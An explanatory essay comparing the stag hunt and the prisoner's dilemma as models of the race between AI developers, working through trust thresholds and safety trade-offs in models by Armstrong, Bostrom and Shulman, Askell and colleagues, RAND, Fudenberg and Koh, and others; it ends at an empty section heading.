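# The stag hunt in models of AI races and AI governance

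## The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the choice AI developers face

Two companies are developing more and more powerful AI systems. Each can race or show restraint, which takes time or money but lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. The result for each company depends on what the other does too, and game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. Writers on AI usually use one of two games to describe this choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, it does better by racing if its rival races, but by showing restraint if its rival does the same.

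Which game developers face matters because the two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if it knew its rival was holding back, so reassurance doesn't help and someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties. In a stag hunt, a developer has no reason to race if it is confident enough that its rival will hold back.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period that September. Martin thought that competing incentives could still make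 a slowdown unlikely, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Whether they do depends a good deal on whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### The two games

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post. If a hare runs past one of them, he goes after it, caring little that the others will lose their deer.

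Rousseau left open how much a hare is worth next to a share of the deer, as the philosopher Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, pointed out. Game theorists have filled the gap with four letters, each standing for one player's payoff. R is the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. The games then differ in how a player ranks these outcomes:

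- Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S.
- Stag hunt, which some writers call the assurance game: R > T, R > P and P > S.

For AI developers, cooperating means restraint and defecting means racing. Here is one developer's side of a game in which both developers face the same payoffs:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer shows restraint** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Developer races** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

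A developer gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing if its rival shows restraint, and 0 from restraint and 2 from racing if its rival races. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. If T, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to reach some capability would capture most of the market, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better for each developer whatever its rival does, by 5 to 4 or by 2 to 0, although both would still prefer getting 4 each from restraint to getting 2 each from racing.

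The two games differ only in how R compares with T, which determines whether a company would want to hold back if it knew that its rivals were doing so. Casual descriptions of the AI race tend to skip this comparison. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios story about the July statement, called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI might be safer if everybody slowed together, while anybody who slowed alone risked losing. Both conditions are equally true of a stag hunt. They put R above P and make S bad, but they don't establish whether R is greater than T.

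The games also differ in their equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual racing. The stag hunt has two in which each side makes a definite choice, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Two developers can keep racing even when both know that mutual restraint would be better for both, because either one's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it stopped alone.

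### How much trust restraint needs

How confident must a developer be before restraint makes sense? Let p be the probability that the rival shows restraint. On average, restraint then pays pR + (1 − p)S and racing pays pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the advantage of restraint if the rival is restrained, weighted by the chance of that. The right side is the cost of having guessed wrong. Solving for the p at which the two sides balance gives the trust threshold:

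p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the example, this is 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of showing restraint should therefore race, even though the game is a stag hunt and it believes its rival will probably show restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where T is 5, R − T is negative, so no value of p is high enough to justify restraint.

Because the threshold is above one half, mutual racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that racing is the better choice when the other developer is equally likely to race or show restraint. At p = 1/2, restraint in the example averages 2 and racing averages 2.5, although mutual restraint would give each developer twice the payoff of mutual racing. The threshold is slightly higher for Skyrms's own hunters. A hare is worth 3 to them whatever the others do, a share of the deer is worth 4, and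 hunting deer alone is worth nothing, so each needs to be 75 percent sure that the others will hunt deer too.

The definition of a stag hunt does not require this, though. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for R, T, P and S, for which the threshold is one half. The order of the payoffs makes an AI race a stag hunt, and so makes mutual restraint possible, but the trust that restraint requires depends on the size of the gaps between payoffs.

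The evidence on how well risk dominance predicts behaviour is mixed. Skyrms described models in which a population drifts towards whatever strategy is doing best, with occasional random changes. In the standard versions, nearly everyone hunts hare nearly all of the time. But he also cited experiments in which people hunted stag despite the risk, and he found that stag hunters do much better once players can choose their partners. AI companies probably can't benefit from this, because they have little freedom to choose their rivals.

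The threshold depends on the payoffs. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) observed that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to go for the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In the formula, his hunger corresponds to a very low S. Lowering S from 0 to −10 raises the threshold from 67 to 92 percent. A company or state that expects ruin from falling behind is in the same position as the hungry hunter.

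Fear of a shared disaster can work the other way. If mutual racing is dangerous enough to bring P down from 2 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to one third and restraint becomes risk-dominant. (Everything else may well not stay unchanged. A disaster that one reckless developer could cause alone would lower T and S too, and the result then depends on which falls furthest.)

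Cooperation is harder with more players. Skyrms noted that the problem of trust multiplies when a hunt fails unless everyone takes part. Suppose four labs face the payoffs in the table, each decides independently, and a single lab that races spoils restraint for the rest. For restraint to be worthwhile, a lab then needs a two-thirds chance that all three rivals hold back, or about an 87 percent chance for each one.

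### Neighbouring games, and repetition

Clifton, following earlier work in sociology, called T − R "greed" and P − S "fear". In a prisoner's dilemma both are positive: a player gains by exploiting a cooperator and also by protecting itself from a defector. In a stag hunt only fear is left. Two other games will come up in the AI models:

- Harmony: restraint is best regardless of what the other side does (R > T and S > P).
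- Deadlock: both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and each races whatever the other does (T > P > R > S).

Deadlock is easy to mistake for a prisoner's dilemma because in both games racing is the better choice whatever the other player does. In deadlock, however, both players also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is built around a deadlock game. In each round players choose safe or unsafe development, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe players do better in that round than two safe ones. The race as a whole becomes a dilemma because unsafe players build up risk along the way. If that risk can rise above roughly 13 percent, two players who always choose safety have a higher expected payoff over the whole race than two who never do.

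A game can therefore look different depending on whether one counts a single round or the whole contest, and this is also true of the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms took a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 and supposed that after every round there was a 60 percent chance of another. Each player is either a constant defector or a conditional cooperator, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Over the expected number of rounds, two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each, and a constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 7. Two constant defectors get 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector gets 4. Those totals form a stag hunt, again with a threshold of two thirds.

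Repetition has turned the problem here into one of trust, but has not removed it. This effect also requires rivals who can see what the other did last time and who expect the contest to continue. Both conditions are doubtful in AI, particularly if one side might reach a capability that decides the contest.

### Arming games

Both games came to AI from the study of arms races. Jervis printed their matrices side by side and interpreted Rousseau's stag hunt as a problem of disarmament. In his version, each state ranks mutual disarmament first, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and finally being disarmed while others are armed. This ranking matches the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 in the table.

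Jervis argued that states with those preferences might still arm, first because they may distrust one another. One hunter may doubt that another understands the situation or can control himself. If he voices the doubt, the others have more reason to defect, which makes his own defection more sensible. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to try to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

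Other writers treat arming as a prisoner's dilemma, and Clifton listed this among the most prominent uses of that game in international politics. According to an article on disarmament from E-IR, an international relations website, which game applies depends on what the states want. If both think mutual disarmament is better than arming alone, they are in a stag hunt. If both value mutual arming, perhaps to keep their standing as military powers, they are in deadlock.

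An arms race looks much the same from outside in all of these games, because everyone arms. The fact that a rival is racing is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if others stopped. People inside the contest can overlook that question too. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered building a railway towards the Persian frontier. Nicholson examined what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building. He never considered the case in which neither built, so he had no value for R and could not have told a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

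Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, based their model of two countries racing to build human-level AI on earlier game-theory models of arms races. The borrowing is reasonable, but in the simple arms race models the winner at least has the weapons, whereas a developer that wins an AI race may end up with a system it cannot control.

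### Two meanings of "cooperate"

Disarmament is a fairly definite idea. Restraint in AI is not, and the literature uses "cooperate" for two quite different things.

In one sense, cooperation means keeping up safety work while still competing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield use this sense in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and warn against confusing it with an end to competition. The model by Abraham and colleagues comes close to this sense. In it, two countries choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk, and one of them builds the technology whichever strategies they choose.

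The other is slowing down or stopping. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm sets its speed of development anywhere from full speed to zero, and a firm that pauses can start again at any time. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. But in the paper's equations, one state still wins the race safely when both have paused, so the "moratorium" is more like very careful development than a halt.

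The two meanings can put the same companies in different games. A company that keeps testing its systems while it competes gives up some speed. One that stops gives up more, which probably lowers S, and a rival that continues then has no competition, which raises T. A halt might also raise R by preventing more accidents, and how these effects balance is an empirical question. But moving from the first meaning to the second could be enough to raise T from 3 to 5 in the table. In that case, two companies that could trust each other to keep up their safety testing would still race if the agreement instead required them to stop.

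## Two accounts of racing: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, examines how much safety several teams would give up for speed as they compete to build the first true AI. In 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what could persuade AI companies to keep up their precautions while they compete. The first paper never mentions the stag hunt and the second mentions it only in footnotes, but both bear on whether trust between developers would be enough to keep them from cutting back on safety.

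### A race decided by capability and corner-cutting

In the 2013 model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works safely with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3, whatever precautions the losers took.

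A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival builds a safe AI gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, while if e is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping seldom changes the winner. When µ is close to zero, skimping determines the winner, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

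Armstrong and colleagues solved the race under three assumptions about what the teams know. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

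Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. But extra teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. The benefit can be small. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that a more divided industry is more dangerous. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

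Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that discovers a rival just behind it has a reason to cut its precautions, but a team without this information can't tell when cutting them would be worthwhile.

This finding depends a good deal on the set-up. Even in the original model, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a small lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In their model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. In other races, the danger when states learn they are close is smaller than the benefit when states learn they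 are far apart and relax. Their historical example is Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Secrecy has another drawback that the 2013 model leaves out, because its teams choose their safety levels once and never respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

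### How much safety trust can sustain

Now take two teams that both know who is ahead. Suppose the leader is ahead by D in capability and has a safety level of s. To overtake it, the laggard must set its own safety below s − D, so winning is worth just under s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to

s > D/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the laggard gains by undercutting any leader whose safety level is above 0.4. Suppose the leader starts out completely safe. The laggard gets 0.5 if it stays behind, but almost 0.8 if it cuts its own safety to just under 0.8 and wins. The leader can regain first place by cutting its safety slightly, the laggard can respond in the same way, and the two can continue in turn. The cutting stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the laggard then gets 0.2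 whether it overtakes or not. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent, and both teams are worse off than at the start, with the leader getting 0.4 instead of 1 and the laggard 0.2 instead of 0.5.

The level of 0.4 is only the safest in a range of equilibria. If a tie counts as a win for the leader, the leader's safety level in equilibrium can be anywhere from D to D/e (here 0.2 to 0.4), provided that the laggard's level is exactly D lower. Armstrong and colleagues use the top of this range without discussing the rest. That seems reasonable, because lower in the range the laggard has chosen a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win. Both teams do better at the top, so their expectations of each other could make some difference to where in the range they end up.

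No amount of trust gets them above 0.4, though. The laggard in the example already believes, correctly, that the leader will be completely safe, and this is what makes overtaking so profitable. Its payoff is 0.8 from racing against a restrained rival (T) and 0.5 from mutual restraint (R), as in a prisoner's dilemma. The leader already gets 1 from mutual restraint, so it would hold back if it could count on the laggard to do the same. But the laggard would race even if it were sure of the leader's restraint.

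This changes once D is at least as large as e. If the lead is 0.6 and enmity is still 0.5, overtaking a completely safe leader is worth less than 0.4 to the laggard, so it does better to accept losing, which is worth 0.5. Full safety is then an equilibrium, and trust could sustain it. Reducing enmity to 0.2 while the lead stays at 0.2 has the same effect. So a laggard probably needs assurance about what the leader will do with its AI afterwards more than about how careful the leader will be. Armstrong and colleagues suggested sharing discoveries, merging teams into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

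A laggard could also promise not to overtake the leader. Askell and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. Such a promise at least addresses the right temptation, but nothing in the model suggests that a laggard would keep it.

The worst case is a tie, when D is zero and the formula gives no safety at all, however slight the enmity. This result is hard to take literally, and it comes from assuming that the smallest edge guarantees a win. The more general conclusion, that close competitors take more risks, doesn't depend on such an extreme assumption. Askell and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and they noted that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, including in races with no finish line.

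### Five reasons to hold back

Askell and colleagues started from a general game between two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly or doesn't. They left the payoffs open. Their test for whether a company should cooperate is the comparison behind the trust threshold, with p again the chance that the other company cooperates:

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Anything that raises the left side or lowers the right side makes restraint more attractive, and the authors named five such factors. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, illustrated them, mostly with examples from other industries:

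| Factor | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose how much they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | S rises | The EU required lead-free solder, so a manufacturer that kept using lead was little threat to the others |
| Low advantage | T falls | A company that ignores the USB standard makes connectors that don't fit most devices |
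| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up a body to evaluate its own plants |

(A footnote in the original paper swaps S and T when it lists these directions, but the inequality shows which way each should go.)

In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a company must be 67 percent sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint makes sense for it too. This threshold falls to 50 percent if any one payoff changes by one point in favor of restraint, with R rising to 5, S rising to 1, T falling to 2 or P falling to 1.

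Larger improvements differ in their effects. Raising R by two points lowers the threshold to 40 percent, and no increase in R can bring it to zero. Raising S by two points brings it to zero, because a company that held back alone would then do no worse than in an all-out race. Lowering P by two points also brings it to zero, but by making an all-out race as bad as being left behind, which is a poor goal. For companies that don't trust each other, low exposure looks like the most useful of the five.

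In the prisoner's dilemma version, with T at 5, improving S or P can't make mutual restraint stable. Only raising R or lowering T can. Askell and colleagues treated the enmity in the 2013 model as a form of exposure, because it makes losing to a rival worse.

### Four strategies

The factors don't say what anyone should do on Monday morning, so the authors proposed four strategies:

- Promote accurate beliefs about the chances for cooperation. Companies may underrate safety risks, or think that their interests conflict more than they do.
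- Collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) or datasets for safety research, within the limits of antitrust law.
- Open more of AI development to oversight, for instance by explaining release decisions, letting visitors into the lab or paying people who find flaws.
- Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. The incentives might be praise and criticism, money, legal penalties or early access to the newest computing power.

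Correcting beliefs helps only where the beliefs are wrong. A laggard in the same position as the one with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5 is right to think it would gain by overtaking a careful leader, so better information won't change its mind. Incentives can, because T falls if the penalty is large enough. Askell and colleagues thought something like this explains why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the consequences of their failures.

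Openness is the strategy hardest to reconcile with the 2013 model, in which knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger. They may be compatible, because Askell and colleagues mainly wanted companies to show how they work and what precautions they take, whereas the dangerous information in the model is how close the teams are. A company could in principle reveal its safety practices and keep its capabilities secret. In practice this may be difficult, since a serious account of what could go wrong with a system also partly reveals what the system can do. Askell and colleagues did not want full openness, and suggested that companies open up gradually and in step, so that each has less to gain from cheating at any one stage.

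### What Askell and colleagues say about the stag hunt

Their main text often seems to describe a prisoner's dilemma. They write that a race to the bottom on safety has "a single equilibrium", in which the companies destroy much or all of what they could have gained by coordinating. A stag hunt would have a second, better equilibrium.

The philosopher Jon Elster defined a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone gains from universal cooperation, yet each person does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues widened this definition by replacing the last condition with "given what we expect others will do". Under their wording, two companies in a stag hunt have a collective action problem only as long as they trust each other too little to cooperate.

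Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name the stag hunt in two footnotes. In one they say that it is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the other they say that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. They don't say that AI development is either game. They call it an open question whether a race would produce a collective action problem, and how bad the problem would be.

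The answer depends partly on how racing affects the company that races. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing gives AI systems at each level of capability less time to contribute to safety research and draws human and AI labour away from that research. If so, racing also damages the racer's own prospects, which would lower T, perhaps below R.

### How repetition changes the game

Askell and colleagues supported their claim about repetition by citing *Managing Local Commons* (1993), in which the economist Seabright discussed fisheries, forests and grazing land. A villager who overgrazes may later lose the other villagers' cooperation. That threat can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as in Skyrms's example.

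Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in each round, and a 75 percent chance after every round that there will be another. The contest then lasts four rounds on average. Each company again either cooperates until betrayed or always defects. Their expected totals are:

| | Rival cooperates until betrayed | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates until betrayed** | 12 | 3 |
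| **Company always defects** | 8 | 4 |

Two cooperators each get 3 per round for four rounds, or 12 in total. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 in the first round and, on average, another 3 from the rounds of mutual defection that follow, for a total of 8. The cooperator gets nothing in the first round and 3 after that. Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, by 12 to 8, and defecting is the better reply to a defector, by 4 to 3, so the game is a stag hunt. Its trust threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent, which is lower than the two thirds in the repeated game that Skyrms described.

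The threshold depends heavily on how long the companies expect the contest to last. If the chance of another round is 90 percent, a company needs to be only about 6 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. If the chance is 60 percent, it needs to be 50 percent sure. If the chance is 50 percent or lower, no level of trust makes cooperation the better choice.

Seabright listed other conditions besides being able to see what the others are doing. The players must care enough about the future, be willing to retaliate when someone defects, and not know which round is the last. If they know, they all defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and by the same reasoning they defect in every earlier round too.

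Askell and colleagues thought that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would favour cooperation, and that their one-shot examples made the problem look harder than it is. But they conceded that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a one-shot game. RAND goes further and argues that the arrival of human-level AI ends the game. In the example, a company that comes to expect a decisive breakthrough soon might lower its estimate of the chance of another round from 75 to 50 percent. That would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the payoffs in each round stayed the same.

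Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also admitted that a choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple. Companies can invest more or less in safety, and one that invests very little may have failed to foresee the consequences rather than decided to defect. An agreement to develop AI responsibly may be so vague that nobody can be sure whether a company has broken it. This matters for a strategy like "cooperate until betrayed", because a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good.

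Trust can therefore break down by accident. Askell and colleagues described spirals in which one company visibly loses trust in another, which then trusts it less in return, and there is some experimental evidence of this sort of reaction. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a race in pairs, and they were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. The findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is at best suggestive about companies that face a shared disaster.

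Askell and colleagues mention a degree of forgiveness as a remedy, so that one error or misreading doesn't set off a spiral of defection. They took the idea from Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a company that overlooks small breaches also makes it easier for its rival to commit them.

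## When the payoffs of an AI race form a stag hunt

The model in Abraham and colleagues' RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also produces a stag hunt if the shared risk is large enough. Two countries each choose between restraint (a baseline pace) and racing (an accelerated pace), and one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks.

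The country that gets to AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

By accelerating, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize, whatever its rival does. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, that gain is 2. The game then depends on whether c is smaller or larger than 2:

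| Shared cost | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game. They don't work out how much trust it requires, but the answer follows from their payoffs. P − S equals the gain from accelerating, and R − T equals c minus that gain, so the trust threshold is

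p\* = (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

When c is 3, a country must be 67 percent sure that its rival will show restraint for restraint to be the better choice. Restraint is risk-dominant only when c is above 4, which is twice the gain.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn smaller returns along the way. Abraham and colleagues say that a low chance of AGI in each round favours cooperation because the interim returns then matter more. This is true only if restraint earns more in the meantime. Suppose c is 3, the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round and each country sticks to one strategy. If accelerating alone earns even 0.12 more per round than mutual restraint, it becomes the better choice and the game is no longer a stag hunt. This is a real concern because companies with better products usually earn more.

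The threat of retaliation can help sustain restraint. If c is again 1 and the interim returns are ignored, a country that abandons restraint gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't, because both countries race from then on. Restraint is worth 6, so abandoning it is better only if AGI has a more than even chance of arriving in that round.

### Losing control as the shared cost

The LessWrong user Ikaxas (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a stricter meaning of restraint, which is not building superintelligence at all. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. With probability q the builder loses control, and then both lose D. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. The payoffs are:

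- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

R is greater than T when q > W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. Ikaxas concludes that an agreement is then feasible in game-theoretic terms, and that verification and assurance are the hard part.

A side does better by showing restraint only if its confidence that the other will do the same exceeds a trust threshold of (1 − q)W/(qD). If D = 9W, this threshold is 81 percent when q is 12 percent and 63 percent when q is 15 percent. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when q > 2W/(2W + D), which is about 18 percent in this example.

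| Size of catastrophe | Stag hunt if q is above | Restraint risk-dominant if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| D = W | 50% | 67% |
| D = 9W | 10% | 18% |
| D = 99W | 1% | 2% |

The thresholds in both models have the same form: the expected gain from racing divided by the expected shared loss. If the loss exceeds the gain, the game is a stag hunt. If the loss is more than twice the gain, restraint is also the better choice for a side that has no idea what its rival will do.

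### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate called the hazard and permanently ends both firms' profits. Restraint here means pacing, or advancing along the threshold no faster than it rises.

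Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Compared with pacing, racing makes a firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if both firms race, and by (1 − g)α if the firm races while its rival's path stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the actual hazard, which may rise.

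In their example α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. They don't match the three resulting cases to the simple games, but the likeness is fairly clear:

| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium | Closest simple game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Harmony |

The prisoner's dilemma does not arise because each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond, so neither can race against a restrained rival for long. When the hazard is below 0.5, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace. The public may still be worse off from racing, since the firms count only their own lost profits. More trust between the firms would not change that.

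Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is on the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival, with an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firm races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow. If it slows down until the rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the model's formulas give the leader about 0.370. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent if the rival keeps racing and raises it by about 7 percent if the rival paces. A leader that could tell at once what its rival was doing would need to be only about 17 percent sure that the rival would pace to justify slowing down. This threshold is much lower than those in the other two models, mainly because the leader can go back to racing.

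In the model, safety research also helps determine which game the firms are in. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. But firms lose the chance to cooperate if capabilities are already far enough past the threshold. Even firms following the pacing strategy will then race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing danger in the meantime.

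### Whether a disaster would hit both sides

All three models assume that racers can't shift the harm from a disaster onto others. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country might be better than another at doing so. If a country could shift half of its loss of 3 onto others, its payoff from accelerating alone would rise from 5 to 6.5. That is more than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint, so it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls would probably not stop at a border, but the harm from a cyberattack using a stolen model might. The stag hunt therefore fits loss of control better than it fits most kinds of misuse.

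Hunter Ash, whom Ikaxas quotes, thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the safety advocates' own view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. So a country that holds back from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

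Ikaxas replies that the chance of losing control deters a builder much as retaliation would. This seems right but incomplete, and Ash's 50 percent figure is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good. But Ash does identify a real difference, which is that retaliation punishes even a successful attacker, while a builder that keeps control goes unpunished.

Another assumption is that a second racer adds no danger to what the first creates. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (Yale Review of International Studies, 2018), an early treatment of the choice facing the United States and China, Ehrik Aldana instead assumes that each state that races adds its own chance of harm. A state's payoffs also depend on how likely it thinks a good or harmful AI is and how much it would gain or lose. Aldana considers four games: the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, the stag hunt and chicken.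 In chicken, each side would race against a restrained rival but hold back against a racing one.

Aldana's numerical example of a stag hunt is a game of harmony, because each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If the other state cooperates, one of the states gets 0.19 by cooperating and −4.81 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. A second racer adds so much danger that the fear of being the only one to hold back no longer gives a state a reason to defect.

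The same thing happens in the RAND model. Suppose one accelerating country still lowers both sides' payoffs by 3, but two lower them by 4. The trust threshold then drops from 67 to 50 percent. If two lower payoffs by more than 5, a country does better by holding back even if the other races. How much danger a second developer adds is partly a technical question. Ikaxas assumes that the first superintelligence will defeat or prevent any other, but agrees in a reply to a reader that harmony becomes much more common if a losing side's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

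### Whether the people deciding believe in the danger

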